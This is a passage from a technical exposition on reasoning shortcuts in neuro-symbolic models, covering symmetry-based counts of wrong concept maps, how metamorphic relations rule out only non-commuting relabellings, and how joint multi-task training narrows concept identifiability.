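Xu argues that Takemura and colleagues define symmetry too narrowly. They use one set of values and apply the same relabelling to every output of the network. That makes sense for digits, but many tasks have concepts of different types. Colour and shape, for example, have no values in common, so the same relabelling can't apply to both.

Xu instead distinguishes three kinds of symmetry. A *global* symmetry uses one relabelling everywhere. A *typed* symmetry uses one relabelling for each type of concept, so it can swap red and blue without changing the shapes. A *componentwise* symmetry can use a different relabelling at each position. A position is a single slot to be filled, such as the colour of the left-hand object or the reading of a 2.

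The componentwise version accounts for the collapses in MNIST-Half. It can cycle the readings of a 2 from 2 to 3 to 4 and back to 2, those of a 3 from 3 to 2 to 1 and back to 3, and those of a 4 from 4 to 3 to 2 and back to 4. This takes the intended map to the first collapse, the first collapse to the second, and the second back to the intended map. The componentwise version also accounts for all 36 EvenOdd maps. Each map uses one shift for the even digits and one for the odd digits, and separate relabellings at the ten positions can turn any of these maps into any other. Xu proved that this works whenever the positions split into independent groups and, within each group, the value at one position determines the values at all the others, with different values there giving different values at each of the others.

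CLE4EVR shows what can go wrong when someone uses the global version where it doesn't fit. Each of its two objects has one of two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes. Under the default rule, the answer is "yes" if the objects agree in colour, shape and material. Leaving size aside, there are 144 combinations of values, of which 12 give "yes". The question here is about these 12 combinations rather than whole concept maps. If the network mistakes one of the 12 for another, its answer is still right. Xu measured how many of the 66 pairs of these combinations are not connected by any symmetry.

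Xu numbered the values of each attribute from 0 and looked for a single permutation of 0, 1 and 2 that could be applied to every attribute while keeping all 12 combinations valid. Colour and material have no value 2, so the permutation must leave 2 unchanged. The only such permutation, apart from the one that changes nothing, exchanges 0 and 1, which swaps red with blue, rubber with metal and cubes with stars all at once. This connects the 12 combinations in six pairs. The other 60 of the 66 possible pairs, or 90.91%, have no symmetry connecting them.

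With a separate relabelling for each attribute, there are 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 symmetries, which connect every combination with every other, so the share of unconnected pairs is 0%. The componentwise version also gives 0%, because the two objects must keep matching and so must use the same relabelling for each attribute. The 90.91% figure came from the numbering. The toroid had no partner only because the configuration file listed it last among the shapes. When Xu reversed the list, the cube had no partner instead.

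An engineer who believed the first figure would look for many separate faults when there is only one fault with several names. Xu does not dispute the shortcut counts of Takemura and colleagues. Those counts depend on how the team encoded the attributes, and its paper doesn't give that encoding for CLE4EVR.

The typed and componentwise versions can also give different results. If the combinations include size, which doesn't affect the rule's answer, 108 of them give "yes". Componentwise symmetries connect all 108. Typed symmetries leave 44.86% of the pairs of combinations unconnected, because relabelling the sizes of both objects in the same way can't turn two equal sizes into two different ones. The typed version applies if the network uses a single size detector for both objects, since any relabelling is then the same for each. The componentwise version applies if it uses two separate detectors,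 which can relabel sizes differently.

### Alternatives that no relabelling explains

Some alternatives remain unconnected even with a separate relabelling at each position. If the product of two digits is 0, the 19 possible pairs are (0, 0), nine pairs with a 0 only on the left and nine with a 0 only on the right. At each position, 0 occurs in ten of these pairs and every other digit occurs in one. A symmetry rearranges the 19 pairs, so it can only replace a digit with one that occurs equally often at that position. It therefore keeps 0 fixed at both positions. It can turn (0, 3) into (0, 7), but never into (4, 0) or (0, 0). Xu found that 57.89% of the possible pairings of these 19 solutions have no symmetry connecting them. For each of the other 31 products that more than one pair of digits can produce, symmetries connect all the solutions.

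The number 0 is special, but Xu also gives an example with no special value. Three positions take values from 0 to 2, and the first must differ from the second and from the third. Twelve combinations satisfy this, six with equal values in the second and third positions and six with different values there. To keep the first position different from the other two, a symmetry has to use the same relabelling at all three, so it can never turn equal values into different ones. The rule only joins two simple requirements with "and", which shows that even very simple relations can leave alternatives of more than one kind.

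In other tasks, the missing symmetry swaps objects rather than values. In one version of the Kandinsky task, the answer is "yes" if two of three objects have the same shape and colour and the third has a different shape. Relabelling shapes and colours in a way that preserves the rule cannot turn a scene where the first two objects match into one where the first and third match. As a result, 81.99% of the pairs among the 162 solutions are unconnected. If objects can also be swapped, the figure falls to 44.72%. A network that treats the objects as interchangeable could make the additional mistake of swapping them.

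Each of these symmetries preserves one particular answer but may not preserve others. Exchanging 0 and 1 in both positions turns 0 + 1 into 1 + 0, which leaves the sum at 1, but it also turns 0 + 0 into 1 + 1, which changes the sum from 0 to 2. A network that used this relabelling throughout would give wrong answers. Xu proved that a relabelling is a symmetry of the whole task exactly when it preserves every answer, and that for the addition of two digits, only the relabelling that changes nothing does so. If a task has only two answers, a relabelling that preserves one also preserves the other.

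### Yes-or-no concepts

For concepts with only two values, such as "pedestrian" or "red light", Xu found an exact criterion for when symmetries account for all the alternatives. A two-valued concept can only be relabeled by swapping its values, so a componentwise symmetry is a choice of which concepts to swap.

Suppose that m combinations lead to an answer and that g choices of flips preserve it, including the choice to flip nothing. Starting from one combination, different choices always lead to different results, so the symmetries connect it with exactly g combinations, counting itself. The m combinations therefore fall into m/g groups of size g. The share of pairs that no symmetry connects is

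1 − (g − 1)/(m − 1).

This is zero exactly when g = m. In that case, applying the flips in some collection to any solution gives all the other solutions and nothing else, and making two of the flips in turn is equivalent to a single flip in the collection. A solution set with this property is an *affine coset*. Equivalently, it is the set of solutions to a list of parity conditions, such as "an even number of these three bits are 1". Xu's theorem is that symmetries explain all the alternatives if and only if the solutions form an affine coset.

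| Task and answer | Combinations (m) | Symmetries (g) | Pairs with no symmetry between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-bit parity, even | 4 | 4 | 0% |
| Car with two concepts, stop | 3 | 1 | 100% |
| "All three are 1", no | 7 | 1 | 100% |
| Driving scenes with 20 concepts, stop and don't turn | 812,250 | 2 | 99.9999% |

These symmetries don't include the car's shortcut that swaps pedestrians with red lights, because it swaps two concepts rather than the values of one. Allowing such swaps would connect "pedestrian only" with "red light only", but "both" would still be separate.

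Xu stresses that a score of 0% makes the solution unique only up to symmetry, so the task may still be unsafe. With a separate network for each bit, parity leaves four possible maps, while the rule "all three are 1" leaves only the intended one, even though its score is 100%. For networks like these, a rule with no symmetries is better.

The same reasoning gives a sufficient condition for the intended map to be unique. Suppose the data contain every combination of concept values, each network receives only its own concept as input, and every concept sometimes affects the answer. Then no network can give a constant output, because the model's answer would no longer depend on that network's concept. Each network must either keep its concept or flip it, so the only maps that remain are the intended one and any that flip one or more concepts without ever changing the answer. If the rule allows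 no such flips, only the intended map remains.

Xu proved that a monotone rule has no symmetries if every concept matters, which covers a large class of rules. A rule is *monotone* if switching a concept from "no" to "yes" can change the answer from "no" to "yes" but never the other way round. The car's rule for stopping is monotone, as is any rule built from "and" and "or" alone. To see why the result holds, suppose that flipping some group of concepts never changes the answer. Then the answer is the same whether the whole group is off or on. Any other setting of the group lies between these two, so it must give the same answer because the rule is monotone. The concepts in the group therefore never affect the answer. The car would have no shortcuts if one network saw only the traffic light, another saw only the road, and the data covered all four combinations.

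Outside such cases, looking for symmetries first is unlikely to save work. Xu showed that if a fast method, even a randomized one, could always decide whether a compactly written rule has any symmetry, then NP problems would have fast randomized algorithms, which most computer scientists doubt. For concepts with more than two values, Xu gives conditions that cover many tasks, but not a complete criterion. Mathematicians have studied a similar question about Latin squares, grids in which every symbol occurs once in each row and column, for decades, and they still compute the symmetries case by case.

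The driving scenes in the last row of the table do have one symmetry, which flips "follow", the concept for following the traffic ahead. Under the rule, the car moves forward if the light is green, if it can follow traffic or if the road is clear, provided that nothing requires it to stop. But every obstacle requires a stop, so if nothing requires one, the road is clear and the car moves forward whatever value the network gives "follow". A network that always got this concept backwards would choose the right action in all 2²⁰ combinations, so more scenes labelled only with the correct action could not reveal the error.

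## What metamorphic transformations can and cannot fix

To catch the network that gets "follow" backwards, an engineer has to check the concept itself. One way is to take photographs of scenes where the car can follow other traffic and paint the traffic out. If the rule is only that the "follow" output must change, the backwards network passes, because its output changes from "no" to "yes" instead of from "yes" to "no". If the rule is that the output must be "no" after the edit, the network fails.

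Both rules are metamorphic relations, which have the form

f(Tx) = S(f(x)) for every input x.

Here f is the function under test, T is the change to the input, and S is the required change to the output. In the first rule, S swaps "yes" and "no". In the second, S changes every answer to "no", so the rule in effect gives the edited photograph a concept label.

Chen and colleagues introduced metamorphic testing, which builds new tests from ones a program has already passed. Testers at the time rarely looked at passed tests again, but Chen and colleagues assumed that the program still had bugs. One of their examples is a program that solves a system of linear equations, Ax = b. Swapping two equations should leave the solution unchanged, so S is the identity. Swapping two columns of A only renames two unknowns, so it should swap the same two entries of the solution. Their sample program had a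 bug in the step that picks which number to divide by. It solved one system correctly, but when they swapped two of the equations, it reported that there was no solution.

### The relabellings that get past a relation

Suppose that f is correct and satisfies the relation, and that a second program always outputs h(f(x)), where h is some relabelling of the answers. (If f reads a concept off the input, h is the concept map α.) The second program satisfies the relation if

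h(f(Tx)) = S(h(f(x))) for every x.

Since f is correct, f(Tx) equals S(f(x)), and the left side becomes h(S(f(x))). The condition is therefore

h(S(y)) = S(h(y)) for every value y that f can output,

or hS = Sh for short. Mathematicians say that h and S *commute*, meaning that the order in which you apply them makes no difference. A metamorphic relation removes exactly the relabellings that don't commute with S. In the linear-equations example, swapping the second and third columns exposes a program that always mixes up the first two of three unknowns, but not a program that doubles all three.

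T no longer appears in the condition, so a cleverer way of changing the input rules out no more relabellings if it requires the same S on the same outputs.

Many popular tests require the answer to stay the same, for example when a tester rewords a question or mirrors a photograph. S is then the identity, which commutes with every relabelling h of the answers, so these tests rule out no relabelling, not even a collapse. They catch a model whose answer depends on the wording, but a forecaster that swaps Argentina and Brazil everywhere will also swap them in the paraphrases and so pass the test.

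The car that has to stop for pedestrians and red lights had 27 surviving maps. Mirroring the photographs rules out none of them. Painting out the pedestrians leaves only two, if the rule is that the "pedestrian" output must switch off and the "red light" output must stay as it was. This rules out the network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights, because its "red light" output switches off when the pedestrian is removed. The two remaining maps are the intended one and one that misses pedestrians when the light is red. Painting out red lights in the same way removes the second. But someone has to find the pedestrians to paint them out, which is not much less work than labelling them.

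### Ten digits on a wheel

A small example shows how relations with a real S combine. A network reads a counter wheel with the digits 0 to 9, on which 0 follows 9, so all arithmetic is modulo 10. Without any checks there are 10¹⁰ concept maps. Turning the wheel by one notch must raise the reading by one:

h(y + 1) = h(y) + 1.

As in the modulo-3 example, the reading of 0 determines all the others. If h(0) = c, then h(y) = y + c, so ten maps remain, one for each value of c.

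Now suppose that gears can also turn the wheel to the negative of its position (from 3 to 7, since 3 + 7 = 10), to three times its position or to twice its position. Putting h(y) = y + c into each relation gives a condition on c:

| Relation added | What it requires | Condition on c | Maps left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add one | h(y + 1) = h(y) + 1 | none | 10 |
| Negate | −y + c = −y − c | 2c = 0, so c is 0 or 5 | 2 |
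| Triple | 3y + c = 3y + 3c | 2c = 0, so c is 0 or 5 | 2 |
| Double | 2y + c = 2y + 2c | c = 0 | 1 |

Doubling rules out the remaining misreadings, but tripling rules out none of them, because the two operations leave different digits unchanged. If S(y) = y, then S(h(y)) = h(S(y)) = h(y), so h must send an unchanged digit to an unchanged digit. Negation and tripling both leave 0 and 5 unchanged (three times 5 is 15, which ends in 5), so neither can rule out a network that confuses 0 with 5. Doubling leaves only 0 unchanged, so it forces the network to read 0 as 0, just as a label would, and "add one" then determines the other nine digits.

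The engineer could have skipped negation and tripling and used only "add one" and doubling. Doubling by itself is not enough, because the map h(y) = ky commutes with every multiplication for any k. A test suite made up only of multiplications would therefore leave at least ten maps possible, including the one that sends every digit to 0.

### The sine function

The standard example in software testing is the sine function. As Segura, Sánchez and colleagues explain in their 2016 survey of the field, a tester can compare a program's answers for sin(12) and sin(π − 12), which should be equal, without knowing either value. Suppose that a program g should compute the sine and satisfies three relations:

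g(x + 2π) = g(x), g(π − x) = g(x) and g(−x) = −g(x).

The first two relations require the answer to stay the same, so every function of the form h(sin x) satisfies them. No other function does, because two angles have the same sine only if the transformations in these relations turn one into the other. The third relation has S(y) = −y, so h must be *odd*, meaning h(−y) = −h(y). The functions that satisfy all three relations are therefore exactly those of the form h(sin x) with h odd, including 2 sin x, sin³ x, −sin x and the program that always returns 0.

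A tester might now add the triple-angle identity, sin 3x = 3 sin x − 4 sin³ x. As a metamorphic relation, it says that tripling the angle must change the output from y to S(y) = 3y − 4y³. For the program that returns 2 sin x, the output at 3x is

2 sin 3x = 6 sin x − 8 sin³ x,

but the relation requires

3(2 sin x) − 4(2 sin x)³ = 6 sin x − 32 sin³ x.

The relation f(3x) = 3f(x) − 4f(x)³ rules out 2 sin x, because its two sides then differ unless sin x is 0. It doesn't rule out −sin x, because both sides just change sign. It also doesn't rule out sin 5x, because the identity holds for every angle, including 5x, so sin(3 × 5x) = 3 sin 5x − 4 sin³ 5x.

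The function sin kx satisfies all four relations for every odd k. Some of these functions would also pass a check against a table of known values. For example, sin 361x equals sin x at every whole number of degrees, because 361° is a full turn plus 1°. A check at half a degree would catch the error, because sin 361x has the wrong sign there.

### The linearity test

A relation can also link three runs of a program. The best-understood case is a test from Rubinfeld, Luby and Blum (1994), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, which *Linearity Testing in Characteristic Two* describes as the first linearity test anyone proposed. In its simplest form, the program f takes n bits and returns one bit. Adding two inputs means adding them bit by bit modulo 2, so 110 + 011 = 101. The function f is *linear* if

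f(x) + f(y) = f(x + y) for all x and y.

The test picks x and y at random and checks this equation. A linear function always passes. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare prove that if f differs from every linear function on more than a share δ of the inputs, each run of the test fails with probability at least δ/2 or 2/9, whichever is smaller. For example, if the program differs from the nearest linear function on about 10% of inputs, each run has at least a 5% chance of failing, and the program has less than a 0.6% chance of passing 100 runs.

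The proof compares f(x) with the values that other inputs imply for it. If f is linear, then f(x) = f(y) + f(x + y) for every y. Let g(x) be the most common value of f(y) + f(x + y) over all y. Where f(x) differs from g(x), at least half of the choices of y give a value other than f(x), and each of these fails the test. The failure rate is therefore at least half the share of inputs on which f and g differ.

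It remains to show that g is linear if the failure rate is below 2/9. Two random voters y and z agree about x when f(y) + f(z) = f(x + y) + f(x + z). Each side equals f(y + z) except when linearity fails, which happens less than 2/9 of the time, so the voters agree more than 5/9 of the time. If the majority at x has a share P of the votes, then P² + (1 − P)² > 5/9, so P > 2/3. Three majorities of more than 2/3 must overlap, so for any x and y some z gives the winning vote for g(x), g(y) and g(x + y) at once. Adding those votes gives g(x) + g(y) = g(x + y).

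A short random test can show, with very little doubt, that a program is close to a linear function, but not which one. Each linear function computes the parity of a fixed subset of the n input bits, so there are 2ⁿ of them, or about 10³⁰ when n is 100. They all always pass the test, including the one for the empty subset, which returns 0 on every input. Any two of them disagree on exactly half of the inputs, so a program can pass every run and still be wrong half the time.

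These surviving functions differ in which bits they depend on, and most of them are not relabellings of the correct answers. The commuting condition counts only relabellings, so other wrong functions may also pass.

Voting can also repair a program f. To find the value at x₀, you pick a random x and compute f(x₀ + x) + f(x). If f differs from a linear function on a fraction δ of the inputs, this gives the linear function's value with probability at least 1 − 2δ. The method removes scattered errors, but if f is close to the wrong linear function, the repaired program computes that wrong function more consistently.

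Rubinfeld and colleagues therefore added a second relation where one was not enough. *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs* (Warmbrand, 2003) describes their tester for programs that compute the remainder of x after division by R. If R is 10, the remainder is the last digit of x. Ten functions satisfy linearity, the last digits of 0, x, 2x and so on up to 9x. The second relation, which Warmbrand calls the neighbor test, is g(x + 1) = g(x) + 1. Ten functions satisfy this relation too, the last digits of x, x + 1 and so on up to x + 9, but only the last digit of x satisfies both.

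Multiplication of whole numbers needs no neighbor test. The tester adds the first factors modulo 2ⁿ, and if the sum wraps around, the relation corrects for it by 2ⁿ times the second factor. A program that returned twice the right product would violate the relation, because its results would require twice that correction.

### How many relations it takes to catch a bug

In experiments on ordinary software, metamorphic testing looks much more powerful than these examples suggest. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2014), in *How effectively does metamorphic testing alleviate the oracle problem?*, made 4,733 faulty copies of five Java programs. Each copy had one small, automatically generated change, such as a different arithmetic operator. Computer science students with three hours of training then had 90 minutes per program to think of metamorphic relations, and they came up with 99 valid ones.

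The researchers scored these relations on a scale where 0 meant catching only the faults that crash the program, and 1 meant catching as many faults as comparing its outputs with the correct program's on 1,000 random inputs. Using all the relations for a program gave scores from 0.96 to 1.18. Scores could exceed 1 because the relations generated different inputs. On average, three to six relations were enough for a score of 0.9. The students' relations also exposed three bugs that nobody had planted.

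Four experienced assessors sorted the relations into groups of similar ones. Relations drawn from different groups caught more faults on average than the same number picked at random. The difference was statistically significant across all five programs combined, but not for two of them individually.

*Metamorphic Coverage* (Ba, Jiang and Rigger, 2025) offers an explanation of why some relations catch more bugs than others: a relation tends to catch a bug when only one of the two runs it compares executes the faulty code. Its example is a program for the absolute difference of two numbers. The program returns x − y if x is larger, and otherwise y − x + 1, where the "+ 1" is a bug. Swapping the numbers exposes the bug, because (2, 3) gives 2 and (3, 2) gives 1. Adding the same constant to both numbers does not, because (2, 3) and (3, 4) both go through the faulty line and give 2.

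Ba and colleagues studied 64 bugs that metamorphic testing had found in database engines, a compiler and logic solvers. For 50 of them, the fix was in code that only one of the paired runs had executed. When they used this difference in executed code to guide the generation of database tests, they found 41% more bugs than with ordinary code coverage. Because the sample includes only bugs that metamorphic testing caught, the 50-of-64 result is weak evidence about the bugs it misses.

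More recent results are less favourable than those from 2014. *Assessing Behavioral Validation in UI Component Test Suites Using Inferred Metamorphic Relations* (2026) examined existing tests for user-interface components. The tests caught 48 of 80 planted faults where they covered a relation, and 38 of 80 where they exercised the behaviour but checked it only weakly, a difference small enough to be due to chance. As expected, they caught none of the 40 faults in behaviour they never exercised.

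There is also no simple rule for how many relations a tester needs. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Complete MR Subsets under Semantic-Mutation Fault Models*, proved that finding the smallest set of relations that catches every fault on a list is as hard as the *set cover* problem, for which nobody knows a fast exact method. Repeatedly adding the relation that catches the most remaining faults gives a set at most about 1 + ln q times as large as the smallest one, where q is the number of faults on the list. The number of fault types doesn't determine how many relations are needed, because one relation may catch faults of many types, and ten faults of the same type may need ten relations if each relation catches only one of them.

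Li and colleagues call a set of relations complete if it catches every fault that at least one candidate relation can catch. They report the remaining faults separately. A relabelling that commutes with every S is one of these remaining faults, so a complete set can still miss it.

The planted faults may not be typical either. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* that the standard single-change method of planting faults cannot produce some kinds of fault. They also report that the share of planted faults a set of relations catches differs from its ability to find real defects.

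### Random faults and coherent relabellings

Liu and colleagues explain their result with an argument about polynomials. A faulty program probably computes something similar to the right function, such as a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most d agree at no more than d inputs, so comparing them at a few random inputs will almost certainly show that they differ. They suggest that a few diverse metamorphic relations work similarly.

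The analogy is weak where it matters for concepts, because comparing two polynomials at an input requires the correct value there, whereas a metamorphic relation compares the program's outputs only with each other. One misplaced minus sign could make a program compute −sin x instead of sin x. Almost any known value would expose the error, since −sin x is wrong at every angle where the sine isn't 0, but the program would still satisfy all four sine relations everywhere.

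The same thing happens if the "+ 1" bug is in both branches of the absolute-difference program, which then always returns |x − y| + 1. Swapping the numbers or adding a constant to both can't expose the error, because it is the same in both runs. Doubling both numbers exposes it, because the output should double but doesn't. But a program that returns three times the difference passes all three checks.

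The counter wheel lets us quantify the difference between random faults and coherent relabellings. "Add one" rules out all but nine of the 9,999,999,999 wrong maps. If faults were random draws from these maps, the relation would miss about one in a billion, and a fault-detection study would rate it as nearly perfect. That rating is useful for programmers' slips, most of which are unrelated to the tests. It is much less useful if engineers train a network on the relation, because training changes the network until the relation holds. A successfully trained network must have one of the ten surviving maps, nine of which are wrong.

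## Training several tasks on the same concepts

An engineer can also constrain a network's concepts by training it on several tasks at once, such as driving both the car and the ambulance. Machine-learning researchers call this *multi-task learning*. The engineer needs the right answers for every task but doesn't have to label the concepts.

### Joint training works like "and"

Suppose there are T tasks, with label functions β₁ to β_T. The loss in joint training is the average of T separate losses, one for each task. If the input determines the concepts and the concepts determine every label, the lowest possible value of each loss is 0, and the intended map reaches it on all the tasks at once. The average can then be 0 only if every loss is 0. A map α therefore survives joint training exactly when

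β_t(α(g)) = β_t(g) for every task t and every g in the support.

A map is consistent with all the tasks together only if it is consistent with each one. Marconato and colleagues proved this in 2023 and pointed out that joint training is equivalent to training on one task whose rule joins the individual tasks' rules with "and". The same holds for networks that mix several maps. Any combination of concepts that such a network gives nonzero probability must lead to the right answer in every task.

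Training on both tasks narrows down the maps only if the tasks share a network. The car's task alone leaves 27 maps. The ambulance's task in an emergency leaves 2² × 2² = 16, because two scenes mean "go" and two mean "stop". If each vehicle has its own network, any of the 27 maps can occur with any of the 16, which makes 432 possible pairs. A shared network has to use one map for both vehicles, and only four maps pass both tasks: the intended map and the three shortcuts that identify every pedestrian correctly.

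He and Li (2025), in *A Learnability Analysis on Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, reach the same conclusion from the theory of learning from samples. They call a task learnable if enough training data makes concept errors arbitrarily rare. For networks that treat all pictures of the same digit alike, they show that a task is learnable exactly when only one assignment of concepts fits all the data. Two unlearnable tasks can therefore become learnable together if only one assignment fits both. The number of examples needed then grows slowly, with the logarithm of one over the acceptable error rate.

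### Sums and products of the same digits

The MNIST-AddMul task from Marconato and colleagues is small enough to check by hand. The network receives one of three pairs of handwritten digits (0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 3) and has to give their sum, their product or both. It reads one digit at a time and can assign it any value from 0 to 9. The digits 4 to 9 never appear, so the counts here cover only how the network reads the digits 0 to 3.

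The sums require

α(0) + α(1) = 1, α(0) + α(2) = 2 and α(1) + α(3) = 4.

The network has to read 0 as either 0 or 1, and that determines how it reads the other three digits. This leaves two possible maps, the correct one and one that sends the digits 0, 1, 2, 3 to 1, 0, 1, 4.

The products require

α(0) × α(1) = 0, α(0) × α(2) = 0 and α(1) × α(3) = 3.

The last equation implies that the readings of 1 and 3 are 1 and 3, in either order. Since the reading of 1 isn't 0, the reading of 0 must be 0. The second equation then holds for any reading of 2, so there are 2 × 10 = 20 maps.

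Only the intended map solves both the sums and the products. The other map that solves the sums sends both 0 and 2 to 1, which makes their product 1 instead of 0. Marconato and colleagues give 8 maps for the products instead of 20 because they let a 2 map only to values from 0 to 3. But their second solution for the sums maps 3 to 4, which is a fifth value. If the network could output only 0 to 3, one map would solve the sums and eight would solve the products.

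The engineer wouldn't have needed all six labels. Given the three sums, either 1 × 3 = 3 or 0 × 2 = 0 alone removes the remaining shortcut. The product 0 × 1 = 0 doesn't, because the shortcut turns it into 1 × 0, which is also 0. Given the three products, the engineer needs both 0 + 1 = 1 and 0 + 2 = 2, but not 1 + 3 = 4.

Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of model on these tasks, with ten runs each. Besides DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks, they used the Semantic Loss, which penalises concepts that don't fit the label but uses a second small network to produce the final answer. The table gives the average F1 scores for the concepts, with the scores for the answers in brackets.

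| Trained on | Maps left | DeepProbLog | Semantic Loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums | 2 | 0.0 (68.1) | 0.0 (99.5) | 0.0 (67.4) |
| Products | 20 | 37.6 (100.0) | 76.1 (100.0) | 78.1 (98.1) |
| Both | 1 | 99.8 (100.0) | 99.8 (100.0) | 98.3 (98.3) |

When the models were trained on products alone, their mistakes were consistent with the 20 surviving maps. In the runs with the best answers, the Semantic Loss and Logic Tensor Networks never read a 2 correctly, and 2 is the digit whose reading doesn't affect any product. DeepProbLog got only the 0 right, the one digit on which all 20 maps agree. He and Li show that if the surviving maps disagree about d of the L concept values, the expected error with unlimited data is at most d/L.

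The results for sums are harder to interpret. The shortcut would produce a concept score of 0.0, since it gets all four digits wrong. But DeepProbLog and Logic Tensor Networks also got many of the sums wrong, so they hadn't learned either of the two surviving maps. The Semantic Loss got nearly all the sums right, but it may not have learned either map, because its second network can compensate for digit readings that give the wrong sum. Even with only two surviving maps, the chance of learning the intended one was far below half.

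### Telling every two combinations apart

The *joint label* of a combination g is the list of right answers to all the tasks for g, (β₁(g), …, β_T(g)). With full support and an unrestricted network, a map α survives exactly when α(g) has the same joint label as g for every g. The tasks therefore identify the concepts exactly when no two combinations have the same joint label. In that case α(g) must be g, because no other combination has g's joint label. If two combinations do share a joint label, the network can report the first as the second and still get every task right.

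The product formula for a single task also works here if we group combinations by their joint label. For the car and the ambulance, "nothing" and "red light" each have their own joint label, while "pedestrian" and "both" share (stop, stop). The count is 1¹ × 1¹ × 2² = 4, as before.

The same test shows whether another task is worth adding. Suppose the engineer adds a lamp that should light up when the car has to stop but the ambulance may go. The two actions determine whether the lamp should be lit, so any map that gets both actions right also gets the lamp right, and the lamp rules out none of the four maps. A buzzer that should sound when there is both a pedestrian and a red light would leave only the intended map, because it should sound in just one of the two scenes that require the same actions from the vehicles.

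If the answers to the existing tasks always determine the answer to a new one, adding the new task rules out no maps, whatever the network or amount of data. Otherwise, the new task is guaranteed to rule out a map only if the network is unrestricted and the data include every combination of concept values. In that case, two combinations that had the same answers on all the old tasks have different answers on the new one, which rules out the map that sends one to the other.

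One task is sometimes enough. Marconato and colleagues give the example of two yes-or-no concepts, coded as 0 and 1, with the label 2c₁ + c₂. Each of the four combinations has a different label (0, 1, 2 or 3), so the task has no shortcuts. A restricted network can also need fewer tasks, as in the earlier example of digit addition with a network that reads each digit separately.

### How many tasks an unrestricted network needs

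If each task has L possible answers, T tasks have at most L^T joint labels. The concepts of an unrestricted network can be identified only if L^T is at least as large as the number of combinations of concept values. With yes-or-no tasks and yes-or-no concepts, there must be at least as many tasks as concepts.

The driving scenes in BDD-OIA fall far short of that. The model already learns four tasks jointly, since each photograph has a yes-or-no answer for moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. Of the 21 concepts, "road clear" follows from the obstacle concepts, which leaves 20 free concepts and 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, combinations. The four answers allow 16 joint labels, but only 12 can occur because the car never has to stop and move forward at the same time. At least one joint label is therefore shared by more than 87,000 combinations.

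Sixteen more tasks would bring the total to 20, but that would be enough only if every task split the combinations evenly. With exactly 20 tasks, each of the 2²⁰ possible lists of answers must match exactly one combination, so the answer to each task must be "yes" for exactly half the combinations. Turning left is correct in only 7 of the 64 combinations of the six concepts it depends on. A yes-or-no answer carries one *bit* of information when "yes" and "no" are equally common. If all combinations are equally common, the answer to this task carries about half a bit. Twenty free concepts contain 20 bits, so it would take at least 41 tasks as lopsided as this one.

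So for an unrestricted network, the task answers must contain as much information about each scene as a full set of concept labels would. Joint training can still be cheaper, because a recording of a human driver supplies the actions for free, while someone has to be paid to label the pedestrians. But if the engineer also has to pay for the extra answers, labelling the concepts may be simpler.

### Tasks with the same blind spot

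Tasks can have enough joint labels and still fail to pin down the concepts, because they may all ignore the same difference. Suppose an unrestricted network reads two digits together and has to give their sum and their product. There are 19 possible sums and 37 possible products, so there are 19 × 37 = 703 conceivable combinations of answers for only 100 pairs of digits. But (3, 8) and (8, 3) have the same sum and the same product.

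The sum and product together determine which two digits are present but not their order, because two numbers with sum s and product p are the solutions of x² − sx + p = 0. Each of the ten doubles, such as (4, 4), has its own joint label. The other 90 pairs form 45 groups of two that share a joint label. This leaves (2²)⁴⁵ = 2⁹⁰ maps, or 2⁴⁵ if the maps must be one-to-one.

| Tasks | Joint labels that occur | Maps left | One-to-one maps left |
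|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 19 | 4.7 × 10⁷⁸ | 1.2 × 10⁴⁹ |
| Product | 37 | 2.0 × 10⁵⁵ | 5.3 × 10³³ |
| Sum and product | 55 | 2⁹⁰ ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁷ | 2⁴⁵ ≈ 3.5 × 10¹³ |
| Sum and difference | 100 | 1 | 1 |

The second task removes nearly all the maps that the first one left, but the network can still reverse the digits in any pair. Adding a third task would remove none of the remaining 2⁹⁰ maps if its answer ignores the order of the digits, as the larger digit and the sum of their squares do. The left digit minus the right digit does depend on the order. If the sum is s and this difference is d, the left digit is (s + d)/2 and the right digit is (s − d)/2, so training on the sum and the difference leaves only the intended map.

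A network that reads one digit at a time can't reverse the order of the pictures, but it can sometimes get the same effect by swapping how it reads two digits. Marconato and colleagues discuss training data with only two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. The sums, 9 and 5, leave 10 × 6 = 60 ways to read the four digits. Training on the products as well, 20 and 6, leaves four, because the network can read every digit correctly, swap 4 with 5, swap 2 with 3, or make both swaps. Marconato and colleagues mistakenly write that only the correct reading remains.

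They also consider adding a different task to the sums, deciding whether the first digit is larger than the second. This leaves five ways to read 4 and 5 and three ways to read 3 and 2, so 15 maps. One of them reads the digits 2, 3, 4, 5 as 1, 4, 3, 6. Adding the comparison leaves more maps than adding the products does, but the comparison depends on the order of the digits, which the sums and products miss, and all three tasks together leave only the intended map. More data for the first task would also have worked here. As Marconato and colleagues note, the sums 5 + 5 = 10 and 5 + 3 = 8 remove every shortcut without a second task.

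Nobody has a general method for finding helpful tasks. Marconato and colleagues suggest generating candidate rules automatically and counting the shortcuts each would leave, but say this takes a lot of computation and requires the true concepts, which are usually unknown. The experimental evidence is also narrow, since their 2026 overview lists successful tests of joint training only for arithmetic with handwritten digits, not for coloured shapes or driving scenes.

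### Concepts that vary continuously

Many features, such as the size or brightness of an object, vary continuously. Researchers in *representation learning* study whether a network trained on several tasks recovers such features, which they call *factors*. In their usual setting, unlike the one above, the network learns how much weight to give each of its internal features for each task, with no fixed rule connecting the factors to the answers.

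Let f(x) be the list of the m true factors of an input x, and let f̂(x) be the list of m features that the network computes. The right answer to each task is a weighted sum of the true factors. Now take m tasks whose weights are *linearly independent*, meaning that no task is a weighted sum of the others. Put the true weights into a matrix W, with one row per task, and the learned weights into a matrix Ŵ. If the network answers every task correctly, then

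W f(x) = Ŵ f̂(x), and so f(x) = W⁻¹Ŵ f̂(x).

If the true factors vary in all m directions, W⁻¹Ŵ must be invertible too, and f̂(x) = L f(x) for some invertible matrix L. The network has kept all the information about the factors but may have mixed them, so one feature could be size plus brightness, for example. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (Lachapelle, Deleu and colleagues, 2022) proves a version of this that also covers classification.

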